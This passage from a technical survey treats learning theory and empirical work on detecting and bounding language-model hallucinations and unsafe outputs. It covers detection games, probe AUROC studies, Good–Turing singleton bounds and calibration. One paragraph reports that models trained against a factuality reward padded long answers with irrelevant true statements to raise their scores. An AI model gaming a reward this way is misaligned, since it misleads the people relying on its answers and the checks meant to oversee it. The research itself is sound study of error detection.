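The obstacle disappears if the learner eventually sees every string with a final label, "safe" or "unsafe". Gold's method for labelled examples then identifies the safe language, because there are countably many pairs of candidates and so only countably many possible safe languages. If the safe language is finite, the learner eventually stops generating strings.

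In the example with remainders, a "safe" label on 7 rules out world 3, every later world and world $\infty$. A "valid" label on 7 rules out no worlds, because 7 is valid in every world and may still appear as harmful. When labels are final, the adversary can no longer let the learner treat 7 as safe and then declare it harmful.

A learner that only has to generate needs fewer labels. If infinitely many strings are safe, it needs a final label only on the strings of $K$. The strings labeled safe then form a complete list of $K \setminus H$, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem applies with $K \setminus H$ as the target. A developer could provide such data by screening all the training text without error and removing whatever is harmful. Adding a separate set of harmful examples to unscreened text would not be enough, because the unscreened text may contain harmful strings that the learner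 has not yet been told are harmful.

The labels also have to apply to individual strings. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees pairs of strings and knows that exactly one string in each pair belongs to the target, but not which one. Suppose the safe language is either $\{a_1, a_2, \dots\}$ or $\{b_1, b_2, \dots\}$. Every pair $\{a_i, b_i\}$ fits both possibilities, so the learner can never tell which strings are safe from these pairs, whereas a single "unsafe" label on $a_1$ would show that the safe language is $\{b_1, b_2, \dots\}$.

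## Learning to detect errors from examples

A developer who cannot stop a model from erring could still build a second program to detect whether it errs. Karbasi and colleagues proved that learning to do this from examples is exactly as hard as identification, even though the detector doesn't have to generate anything or name the target language.

### The detection game

The adversary picks a target language $K$, an order in which to list its strings, and a set $G$ of all the strings the model can output. $G$ can be any set of strings and need not be one of the candidate languages. At each step, the detector

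1. sees another string of $K$,
2. asks, for finitely many strings of its choice, whether they belong to $G$, and
3. gives a verdict on the model: "clean" if it thinks that $G$ contains only valid strings, and "flawed" otherwise.

The detector gets no feedback on whether its verdicts are correct. It succeeds if all its verdicts are correct from some finite step onward. It is allowed to check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate language, although for some content policies no program can perform this check.

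By the theorem, a countable collection has a detector that succeeds for every $K$, every $G$ and every order of examples if and only if the collection is identifiable in the limit, that is, if it meets Angluin's condition.

### Both directions of the proof

If some learner can identify the target language $K$, the detector can use that learner's current guess. At step $t$, it checks the first $t$ strings in a fixed order and outputs "flawed" if any of them belongs to $G$ but not to the guessed language. Once the guess has settled on $K$, the detector never outputs "flawed" for a clean model. If $G$ contains an invalid string, the detector reaches that string after finitely many steps and outputs "flawed" from then on.

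For example, removing $\mathbb{N}$ from the running family makes the family identifiable. Let the target be $E_2$, and let the model's output set $G$ consist of the even numbers, 1, 3 and 101. Once 3 has appeared, the learner's guess stays at $E_2$. At step 101, the detector checks 101 and finds that it belongs to $G$ but not to $E_2$.

The other direction turns a detector into a learner that identifies the target. At step $t$, the learner selects the candidate languages among the first $t$ that fit the examples. It runs a separate copy of the detector on each one, treating that language as a model's output set, and outputs the first candidate that the detector labels "clean".

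Suppose the languages are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, and the target is the multiples of 4. The example 8 rules out the multiples of 3. No example can ever rule out the multiples of 1 or of 2, because they contain the whole target. But as output sets they contain invalid numbers, such as 2, so the detector eventually calls both "flawed". The multiples of 4 fit every example, and the detector eventually calls them "clean", so the learner names them from then on. (This collection does have a detector, because it is identifiable: the number $i$ is a telltale for the multiples of $i$.)

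In general, examples eliminate the earlier candidates that are missing part of the target, and the detector eliminates those that contain the target and more. The learner only has to wait for the finitely many candidates up to the target's place on the list. The reduction for safe generation in the previous section failed because it had to wait for infinitely many.

### A model that can output every number

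The running family is not identifiable, so it has no detector. To see this directly, let $G$ be the set of all positive integers, so that the model is clean if the target is $\mathbb{N}$ and flawed if the target is any $E_n$. The adversary can reuse its strategy from Gold's game, revealing the next odd number whenever the detector outputs "flawed". The detector must eventually do so at every stage, because the target could be the smallest $E_n$ that fits the examples so far. The resulting list contains every positive integer, so the target is $\mathbb{N}$ and the model is clean, but the detector has output "flawed" infinitely often. Questions about $G$ would not have helped, since the detector could be told from the start that $G$ contains every positive integer and still be unable to learn which numbers are valid.

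As in safe generation, a more patient adversary can make the errors frequent, although the paper does not discuss this. For this model, a detector again cannot guarantee a long-run share of wrong verdicts below 50%, but it can guarantee exactly 50% by alternating between the two verdicts.

Errors are easy to detect in some other models, such as a $G$ that contains only finitely many odd numbers. The detector can output "flawed" while some odd number it has found in $G$ is missing from the examples, and "clean" otherwise. This works because every valid odd number eventually appears in the examples and an invalid one never does. A developer can therefore make detection possible by building a narrower model, though it will cover fewer valid outputs.

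A similar rule works for every finite $G$, whatever the collection. It outputs "flawed" until every string in $G$ has appeared as an example. Strictly speaking, the impossibility therefore does not apply to a real model with a limit on the length of its outputs. But the rule treats every string it hasn't seen as an error, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens, so no developer can wait for all the valid ones to appear.

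### Adding labelled errors

In the second version of the game, the adversary lists every possible string and correctly labels each one as valid or invalid. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is then possible for every countable collection. Their detector outputs "flawed" if $G$ contains any string labelled invalid so far, and "clean" otherwise.

The detector checks whether the model can output any string on a growing list of known errors. A model with no invalid outputs always passes. If the model can output an invalid string, that string's label arrives after finitely many steps, and the model then fails the check. The detector uses neither the valid examples nor the list of candidate languages, so the argument also works for uncountable collections.

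The detector's "flawed" verdict is always correct and final, whereas "clean" means only that no known error is among the model's possible outputs. Suppose the target is $E_0$, the labels arrive in numerical order, and the model can output the even numbers and 1,000,001. The detector then outputs "clean" a million times before it correctly outputs "flawed". The adversary could delay the decisive label for any number of steps, so the theorem gives no bound on how long the detector takes to become correct. The detector also has no way to confirm that its "clean" verdict has become reliable.

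The theorem also gives no error rate, because $G$ contains no probabilities. A model that outputs an invalid string half the time and one that does so once in a billion outputs both count as flawed. A model that gives every string a positive probability is flawed whenever any string is invalid, so no detector is needed. A more useful detector would determine whether the share of invalid outputs exceeds some threshold. Karbasi and colleagues suggest a density-based version of this as an open problem.

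### Does the theorem support human feedback?

Karbasi and colleagues see their results as theoretical support for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The theorems show that labelled errors can make an otherwise impossible detection task possible. But the positive theorem assumes that every string is eventually labelled, whereas human raters see a small sample that developers have chosen. As with breadth, the impossibility can return if the labels cover only a limited range.

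Complete labelling is not always necessary. In the running family, the usual valid examples and one odd number labelled invalid are enough. Until that label arrives, the detector can assume the target is $\mathbb{N}$. After that, only finitely many $E_n$ remain possible, and the detector can use the smallest one that fits. Karbasi and colleagues also leave open how many labels are needed in general.

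The labels also have to be correct. Suppose the model can output 1 and all the even numbers, and raters wrongly label 1 as invalid when the target is $E_1$. The detector then receives the same data as it would with correct labels if the target were $E_0$. All the model's outputs are valid if the target is $E_1$, but 1 is invalid if the target is $E_0$, so a single uncorrected mistake makes reliable detection impossible. For pairs with opposite labels, Li and colleagues prove that any two candidate languages can produce the same data if the number of wrong pairs may grow without limit, even as slowly as $\log\log n$, which is about three wrong pairs in the first billion.

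Preferences contain less information about validity than labels do. If a rater prefers one of two answers, both may still be false.

The detector in the proof also does not generalise, because it recognises an error only if someone has labelled that exact string. Detectors used in practice have to classify outputs that nobody has labelled, so whether a limited sample of labels is enough is an empirical question.

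### Trained detectors on familiar material

Many recent detectors are probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is wrong. Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Probes can do very well on material like their training data. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, report an average score of 0.95 for a simple linear probe on three models and three datasets. However, they used prepared true and false answers instead of answers the models had written.

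Results vary more across a wider range of tasks. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, training and testing the supervised detectors on separate parts of the same dataset. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one well-known probe scored 0.93 on the use of software tools but only 0.67 on summaries. No type of detector was consistently best, and detectors with access to a model's activations did not always do better than those with access only to its output probabilities.

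A detector can also score well on a dataset by recognising the task rather than the errors. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents or data. With one Llama model, 86% of the responses that turned structured data into text contained hallucinations, compared with about half on the other tasks. A rule that flagged every data-to-text response and no others scored 0.71, close to the 0.75 of the best detector in the comparison.

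### Trained detectors on new material

The same researchers then took detectors trained on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. All scored between 0.48 and 0.55 overall.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) ran a broader test in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, using 1,000 questions from each of six areas: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. For each of five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained a classifier on one area at a time and tested it on all six. Scores fell sharply outside the training area. Some of the drop may come from the change of task rather than subject, since the finance questions ask for the sentiment of a phrase and the code questions ask whether a program has a vulnerability.

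Wider training data seems to help. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on about 25,000 responses, most of them long answers on many subjects. A language model with web search had labelled the names, dates, citations and similar details in the long answers as supported or unsupported. The researchers tested the probes on medical questions and mathematics problems, neither of which was in the training data.

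| Study | Training data | New test data | AUROC on familiar data | AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubanowska and colleagues, linear probe | RAGTruth | SQuAD | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi, average | One of six areas | The other five areas | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Obeso and colleagues, linear probe | Mostly long factual answers | Medical questions | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Obeso and colleagues, linear probe | Mostly long factual answers | Mathematics problems | 0.87 | 0.86 |

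All three studies include linear probes or similarly simple classifiers, so the large differences in transfer probably come more from the data than from the type of detector. Obeso and colleagues found further evidence for this. Their probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, however many trivia examples were used. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short ones.

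The form of the answers can matter even when the questions stay the same. In a small pilot, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on prepared answers to 817 questions, and it scored 0.94 on answers of the same kind. The main direction in the activations that separated true from false prepared answers scored 0.48 on the model's own answers. This comparison is somewhat unfair because a single direction contains less information than the full probe, but in a related model such a direction still scored about 0.82 on prepared answers.

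Some newer methods lose less performance on unfamiliar data. In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026), probes trained on trivia questions scored 5 to 16 percentage points lower on two new datasets than probes trained directly on those datasets. In *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026), a method trained on general questions beat the strongest earlier probe by 10 to 21 points on biomedical questions. But *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) found that neither a new probe nor a linear one transferred robustly when tested on whichever of three datasets it had not been trained on.

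Even the detectors that transfer well miss many errors. The best probe from Obeso and colleagues catches about 70% of the fabricated details in medical answers when it is allowed to flag 10% of the correct ones. Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 such details, of which 50 are fabricated. The probe would flag about 35 of the fabricated details and miss about 15, and it would also flag 95 correct ones. The labels used to calculate these rates are also imperfect. When the researchers inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, their labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

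### Using a detector to train the model

Reward models are the detectors closest to human feedback. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 475 factual prompts written by people, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. The reward model with the best overall score chose the accurate answer 85% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A general language model adapted to act as a judge reached 87%. The test guarantees that exactly one answer is accurate, but a detector in use often has to judge a single answer without knowing whether a better one exists.

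Training also changes the model the detector judges, whereas the detection theorems assume that $G$ stays fixed. The new model may then earn high scores for something other than accuracy. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined automatic rewards intended to make models more factual. One of them, FactGRPO, depended on how many of a response's claims had support and gave almost no weight to relevance, so its score rose as models added true statements that did not address the question. Such filler appeared in about two fifths of the long responses from every method that answered at length. Two other rewards in the study favoured format or brevity. A detector that worked well on the original model's outputs must therefore be retested on the outputs of the model trained against it.

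## Calibrated models and facts seen only once

The limits described so far are for the worst language in a collection or the worst order of examples. Kalai and Vempala derived a limit that a developer can estimate from a real training set by counting the facts that appear only once. It applies to calibrated models and arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday.

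### Estimating the probability of the unseen

Suppose a source produces true statements at random, and a learner has seen $n$ of them. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement is new to the learner. The learner can't calculate it, because it depends on statements that haven't appeared. But Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the singleton rate, the fraction of the $n$ statements that appear exactly once.

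For example, suppose ten examples contain statement A four times, B three times, and C, D and E once each. The estimate is 3/10. To see why, suppose we treat one of the ten, chosen at random, as the last. It was new only if it was C, D or E, which has probability 3/10. Strictly, this estimates the missing mass after nine examples, but that is usually close to the missing mass after ten.

The general calculation is almost as short. If statement $y$ has probability $p(y)$, it is absent from all $n$ examples with probability $(1-p(y))^n$, and it appears exactly once with probability $n\,p(y)(1-p(y))^{n-1}$. The averages over all possible samples are therefore

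$$\text{missing mass} = \sum_y p(y)\,(1-p(y))^{n}, \qquad \text{singleton rate} = \sum_y p(y)\,(1-p(y))^{n-1}.$$

The sums differ only in the exponent, and their values differ by at most $1/n$. Any single sample also has random error, which is small when the sample is large. With a million examples, the estimate is within about 0.7 percentage points of the missing mass at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution.

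The singleton rate is a share of examples, not of distinct facts. Suppose 1,000 training sentences give the birthdays of eight celebrities 100 times each and those of 200 other people once each. Of the 208 people, 96% appear only once, but the singleton rate is 20% because only 200 of the 1,000 sentences are about them. The estimated chance that the next sentence is about someone new is therefore 20%.

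### A random world

In Kalai and Vempala's model, each document contains at most one statement from a large finite set. Chance determines which statements are true and how often the source produces each of them. Any statement that the source never produces counts as a hallucination. The model makes two main assumptions:

- False statements far outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability.

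Suppose, for example, that a million true statements are picked at random from a trillion candidates, and that which of them are common and which are rare is also random. Even a learner given this procedure has no basis for favouring one unseen statement over another.

To check whether a model is calibrated, we put all statements to which it gives the same probability into one group. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the average of the actual probabilities. Here is a small example:

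| Statement | Actual probability | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 40% |
| C | 20% | 10% |
| D (false) | 0% | 10% |

This model is perfectly calibrated, because A and B have an average probability of 40%, and C and D have an average of 10%. But it produces the false statement D 10% of the time.

Miscalibration is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the group averages. A model that always outputs A never hallucinates, but its miscalibration is 50%. It assigns 100% to A and 0% to each of the others, while the group averages are 50% for A and about 16.7% for each of the others.

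Kalai and Vempala define calibration for whole statements because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Calibration for individual words would also mean little, since older models that predicted each word from the previous two had it but mostly produced gibberish.

A model that matched the actual probabilities exactly would be calibrated and never err, so calibration does not force every model to hallucinate. But to build such a model, a learner would have to know which unseen statements are true.

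### The bound and its proof

Kalai and Vempala prove that, whatever the learning algorithm, with probability at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|} - \frac{6.2}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $|F|$ is the number of true statements and $|H|$ the number of false ones.

To see how the proof works, take the world with a million true statements out of a trillion. Suppose 600,000 of the true statements appear in the training data and the missing mass is 20%.

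1. A calibrated model must give the unseen statements a total probability of about 20%. Averaging within groups could move some of this probability to statements that have appeared. To move much of it, however, a group would have to contain many of the unseen truths and few other unseen statements, and the learner doesn't know which ones are true.
2. Only 400,000 of the nearly one trillion unseen statements are true, or one in 2.5 million. The model cannot tell which, so on average almost all of the 20% goes to false statements.

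The expected hallucination rate is therefore very close to 20%. A miscalibrated model may give less probability to the unseen statements, but the reduction is at most the amount of miscalibration. The last two terms of the bound allow for bad luck in the choice of world and in the sample. The first is only 0.03% in this example.

No general bound can be much higher. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs a random unseen statement with probability equal to the singleton rate, and otherwise a random statement from the training data. It would be a terrible language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and its hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate.

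The assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true can be relaxed. Suppose everyone eats one random lunch a day at a random place. A report of one person's lunch rules out every other lunch for that person on that day, so unseen statements are no longer equally likely to be true. If no unseen statement is more than $r$ times as likely to be true as the average one, and the same holds for expected probabilities, the term with $|F|/|H|$ is multiplied by $r$.

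For birthdays, that term is large even without this factor. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so the term is 300/364, or 82%, and the bound is useless unless the singleton rate is higher.

### Birthdays and "I don't know"

The later theorem by Kalai and colleagues handles birthdays much better and includes prompts and abstention. For each prompt, chance picks one correct answer from a list, independently of all other prompts. The source gives that answer with some probability and otherwise responds "I don't know". The singleton rate is now the number of prompts that receive an answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples $N$. If every prompt has $m$ wrong answers, then with probability at least 99%,

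$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is a weaker measure of miscalibration, based only on responses to which the model gives a probability above $1/m$. It is the difference between how often the model and the source produce such responses. An auditor can estimate it by comparing a sample of the model's outputs with a sample of training data.

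Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient, perfectly calibrated algorithm that nearly matches the bound. With probability at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \;\le\; \text{singleton rate}\times\frac{m}{m+1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published the theorem again, and the constants are the same.

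With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration ($\delta = 0$), the formulas give these values:

| Training examples | Lower bound for every algorithm | Upper bound for the matching algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With 100 million examples, a developer therefore cannot guarantee a 10% error rate for a calibrated model. The theorem does not rule out that guarantee with one million examples, but this is because a larger allowance for chance weakens the lower bound, not because the matching algorithm errs less often.

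The proof in the supplement to the 2026 article relies on the training data containing no information about the birthdays of people who never appear with an answer. We can therefore treat those birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training ended, so the model can't distinguish the correct dates from the wrong ones better than by guessing. The proof then turns this into a bound on the error rate, using a link between generating and classifying that the next section explains.

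The matching algorithm memorises every answer in the training data. For people whose birthdays it has not seen, it abstains exactly as often as the source does and otherwise outputs one of the 365 dates at random. All its errors are about these people, and its answers about them are wrong 364 times out of 365.

If the algorithm instead always abstained for those people, it would never err. But it would abstain more often than the source, which would raise $\delta$ to about 20% and make the lower bound trivial. Adding more "I don't know" responses to the training data is not enough to produce this behavior, because a calibrated model abstains about as often as the source, and in this theorem the source's abstentions do not depend on what the model has seen.

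Calibration is a natural result of pretraining, which minimises a loss that is high when the model gives the training text a low probability. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all responses above the threshold by a common factor, then rescaling all probabilities so that they sum to 1. They show that $\delta$ is the rate at which the loss changes as this factor moves away from 1. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small adjustment to the factor would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment should end up with a small $\delta$.

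### Testing the effect of singletons

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested these relationships by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. Their simplest models predicted each item in a list from the item before it. Each model learned from 10,000 lists, each containing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

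This is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose, but it means the singleton rate alone was a poor estimate of the hallucination rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably with the type of model and the data, so they tested only the direction of each effect.

They then made the models miscalibrated on purpose by counting some of the training examples twice. Counting 312 of the 5,000 examples (about 6%) twice halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Counting every example twice has no effect, because all the probabilities stay the same.

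In a second set of experiments, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned two T5 models and two GPT-2 models on synthetic biographies. In one test, with a singleton rate of about 28%, they trained the smaller T5 model normally for the first two thirds of training and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. The hallucination rate fell by about 40%. The model's accuracy at completing facts such as a person's birthday stayed about the same as before the repetition, though it would have continued to improve slowly with normal training.

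The effect of timing varied by model. Repeating examples at the end of training reduced hallucinations in both T5 models but increased them in both GPT-2 models. Repeating them at the start reduced hallucinations by 8–10% in the GPT-2 models and had little effect on the T5 models. Doing both had little or no effect on any of them. More miscalibration therefore does not reliably reduce hallucinations. The theorem does not imply that it would, because miscalibration lowers only the bound on the hallucination rate, and the actual rate can stay above that bound.

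Miao and Kearns think the repetition works by making the model more confident about some of the facts it has learned, so it generates fewer low-confidence claims. They warn that the model may also bring up the repeated facts too often. All four models are small by current standards, and the biographies are much more uniform than ordinary text.

### Giving up calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that being less calibrated helps a model avoid hallucinations only if the model also gives less probability to statements outside its training data. They call this probability the innovation rate. By itself, the bound might suggest that being less calibrated is enough.

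The hallucination rate can't exceed the innovation rate, because the training data contain only true statements and every hallucination must therefore come from outside them. For the other direction, Das and Srivastava assume that there are at most $K$ true statements and that the $|U|$ unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. Then, for any model, calibrated or not, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

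$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{innovation rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{K}{\eta\,|U|}\right).$$

In the world with a million true statements out of a trillion, setting $\eta$ to 1% makes the factor in brackets 99.99%. If a model gives 5% of its probability to unseen statements, its hallucination rate is therefore almost exactly 5%. The rate is about the same whether the model spreads that 5% over many statements, most of which are false, or puts it all on one, which is almost certainly false.

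This result does not depend on the amount of training data. Kalai and Vempala's bound has that property only under their assumption about expected probabilities. Without it, their bound weakens as the data grow, and in this example it is useless from about 10,000 examples onward. Das and Srivastava can also convert their result into a bound based on missing mass without that assumption, but the conversion divides the missing mass by $K+1$, which is about a million here. The innovation rate is more useful, and a developer can measure it by checking what fraction of the model's outputs is absent from the training data.

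Das and Srivastava tested the relationship with simple models trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. The innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate as measured by human and AI judges. However, the judges decided only whether each text could be a review, so the test measured whether the outputs made sense more than whether they were true.

*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) does not assume calibration either. In its first theorem, the learner must choose between two finished models. Model 1 outputs a random number between 0 and 0.5, and model 2 outputs one between 0.5 and 1. In one world, every number in the lower half is valid, but only a finite random set of many millions is valid in the upper half. In the other world, the halves are swapped. In both worlds, half of the training examples come from each half.

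After 1,000 examples, the learner has probably seen 1,000 different numbers spread over both halves, so it cannot tell which world it is in. Only repeated numbers would help, since the finite set would eventually produce some. If the learner picks the wrong model, practically every output is invalid. Wu and colleagues prove that for every learner and any fixed number of examples, there is a world of this kind in which the learner picks the wrong model with probability of about one third or more, even though the other model almost never produces an invalid output.

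A learner that can build any model could just repeat the training data. Wu and colleagues therefore add a requirement. In one version, the model must give unseen statements at least as much probability as the source does. In effect, this sets a minimum innovation rate equal to the missing mass.

An example with 2 million rare statements, half of them true, illustrates their worst case. Suppose the source produces a random true one 1% of the time and otherwise repeats a single common fact. After 10 million examples, about 95,000 of the rare truths have appeared, and the missing mass is still 0.9%. The model must therefore assign a probability of at least 0.9% to unseen statements. Slightly more than half of those are false, so its expected error rate is almost 0.5%.

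With enough data, a learner can meet the requirement and still have a low error rate. The amount needed depends on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of statements that could be true or false in every possible combination. For birthdays, this equals the number of people, because one date for each person can be right or wrong independently of the others, but two dates for the same person can't both be right. Wu and colleagues prove that an error rate of $\varepsilon$ requires at most roughly the VC dimension divided by $\varepsilon$ examples, apart from a logarithmic factor. For birthdays and an error rate of 1%, this is on the order of 100 examples per person, by which point few facts are likely to be singletons.

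### Facts the bounds do not cover

Many facts follow patterns. A model that has never seen the statement "17 < 252,395" can still work out that it is true, so there is no statistical reason for it to err. One ordinary fact can also imply another. If the training data report that someone had lunch at a certain café on Tuesday, a model can correctly infer that this person has been there. Even if the training data never include that statement, it is far more likely to be true than a random one. The same applies to undesired outputs other than falsehoods. Instructions for making weapons, for example, have recognisable features, so a model does not have to guess which unseen texts contain them.

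The bound also doesn't cover facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the capitals of countries, which language models rarely get wrong. Kalai and Vempala expect most references to books and articles to appear repeatedly, because authors and libraries list them in many places. If so, invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, must have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity to store facts. A developer can apply the bound separately to each type of fact, and the result may be high for birthdays and close to zero for references.

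More data does not necessarily reduce the singleton rate. In many kinds of data, a few items are very common and many are rare, and the share that appears only once can stay roughly constant as the data set grows. Developers remove duplicates from their training data, which can make the singleton rate misleading. If they reduced every fact to a single copy, the singleton rate would be 100% regardless of the missing mass.

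Retrieval, which lets a model look up documents before it answers, can supply facts missing from the training data. Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, and a register covers nine tenths of the missing mass. If the model always uses the register correctly, the floor falls to about 2%. Das and Srivastava treat the training data and the searchable documents as one larger set of observed statements. The model can still hallucinate if it produces statements outside that set.

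The bounds for calibrated models may not apply to chatbots that have had further training. On a multiple-choice test, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues argue that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should not hallucinate. A developer can therefore promise a low error rate on birthdays, provided the model abstains more often than would be expected from its training data.

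## Generating validly is at least as hard as judging validity

The bound on birthdays is a special case of a theorem that covers errors of any kind. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model that rarely produces invalid outputs would also be good at judging whether a given output is valid. A model that cannot tell valid outputs from undesired ones must therefore either err or be poorly calibrated.

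### The is-it-valid test

Let $V$ be a finite set of valid strings and $U$ a finite set of undesired ones. We leave out prompts for now. The training text comes from a source that produces string $x$ with probability $q(x)$ and never produces an undesired string. The model produces $x$ with probability $p(x)$.

Each question in the is-it-valid test is a single string. With probability 1/2, the string comes from the source, so it is valid. Otherwise, it is drawn uniformly at random from $U$. The task is to label the string "valid" or "undesired".

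A language model's probabilities can serve as judgements in this test without further training. A string $x$ counts as "valid" if $p(x) > 1/|U|$ and as "undesired" otherwise. The threshold $1/|U|$ is the probability each undesired string would have if the model produced only undesired strings, all equally often.

Some strings are easy to judge. A misspelled greeting looks different from a correct one, and language models rarely misspell words. But a wrong birthday for a stranger looks just like the right one. Kalai and colleagues prove that

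$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|U|} \;-\; \delta.$$

Here $\delta = |p(A) - q(A)|$ is the calibration gap, the weaker measure of miscalibration from the bound on birthdays, and $A$ is the set of strings the model labels "valid".

For example, suppose there are 10 valid strings, which the source produces equally often, and 1,000 undesired ones. The model has learned six of the valid strings and gives each the correct probability of 10%. It spreads the remaining 40% evenly over the other 1,004 strings, so each gets about 0.04%, which is below the threshold of 0.1%. The model therefore mislabels the four valid strings it has not learned, which make up 20% of the test. Since $\delta = 0$, the theorem gives an error rate of at least $40\% - 1\% = 39\%$, and the actual rate is 39.8%.

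### The proof

Let $B$ contain all strings outside $A$, which the model labels "undesired". The model can make two kinds of mistakes on the test.

1. It may label an undesired string "valid". Each such string appears in the test with probability $1/(2|U|)$, but the model outputs it with a probability above $1/|U|$. These strings therefore add at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.
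2. It may label a valid string "undesired". Such strings appear in the test with probability $q(B)/2$, and twice that is $q(B)$. The model gives $B$ a total probability of at least $q(B) - \delta$. Valid strings in $B$ can account for at most $|V|/|U|$ of this, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|U|$. The rest, at least $q(B) - |V|/|U| - \delta$, goes to undesired strings.

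Adding the two parts gives the theorem. The proof with prompts is almost the same, except that the ratio $|V|/|U|$ becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of undesired ones. For birthdays, this is 2/364, or about 0.5%.

The singleton bound follows from this version. The model can do no better than chance on test questions about birthdays missing from its training data, so twice the misclassification rate is at least roughly the missing mass.

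The theorem works in only one direction, because a model that judges validity well can still generate many errors. Suppose there are a million possible falsehoods, and a model outputs the same one 30% of the time. The rest of its outputs are valid, and it labels them correctly. Its error rate is 30%, but that falsehood makes up only one in two million test questions. A low misclassification rate on this test therefore doesn't guarantee a low error rate.

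Labelled errors do not remove the problem either. They helped in the detection game because every string eventually received a label, but the is-it-valid test includes strings that nobody has labelled. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with photos of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs if it sees enough labelled photos, but no number of photos labelled with birthdays will help it predict a new pet's birthday.

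### Why pretraining makes the gap small

As the previous section explained, a model with a calibration gap could lower its pretraining loss by rescaling the probabilities of the strings in $A$. The loss is the average of $-\ln p(x)$ over strings from the source. If we multiply the probabilities in $A$ by a factor $s$ and then divide all probabilities by $Z = 1 + (s-1)\,p(A)$, so that they again sum to 1, the loss changes by

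$$\ln Z - q(A)\ln s.$$

At $s = 1$, the slope of this expression is $p(A) - q(A)$, which is $\delta$ apart from its sign.

Suppose the source produces strings in $A$ 80% of the time and the model only 70% of the time, so $\delta$ is 10%. Setting $s = 12/7$ raises the model's share to 80% too and lowers the loss by about 0.026. The strings in $A$ stay above the threshold and the others stay below it, so $\delta$ drops to zero.

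This argument assumes that training finds the adjustment, and it concerns the loss on fresh text. A model that only repeats its training text has a very low loss on that text, but its calibration gap equals the missing mass (as long as there are more undesired strings than training texts), which is how it avoids errors without violating the theorem. The model that always outputs "I don't know" also avoids errors by having a calibration gap. If the source gives that response 5% of the time, the gap is 95%.

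A small gap does not show that a model has learned which strings are valid. A model that gives every string the same probability has a gap of zero, because no string's probability exceeds the threshold, yet nearly all its outputs are undesired if $U$ is much larger than $V$.

### Harmful outputs and flawed training data

Because the proof uses only membership in $U$, the theorem also covers harmful outputs. However, the bound is often vacuous for them because harmful text is usually rarer than harmless text, unlike wrong birthdays, which far outnumber right ones. If 1% of plausible strings are harmful, then $|V|/|U|$ is 99 and the lower bound is below zero.

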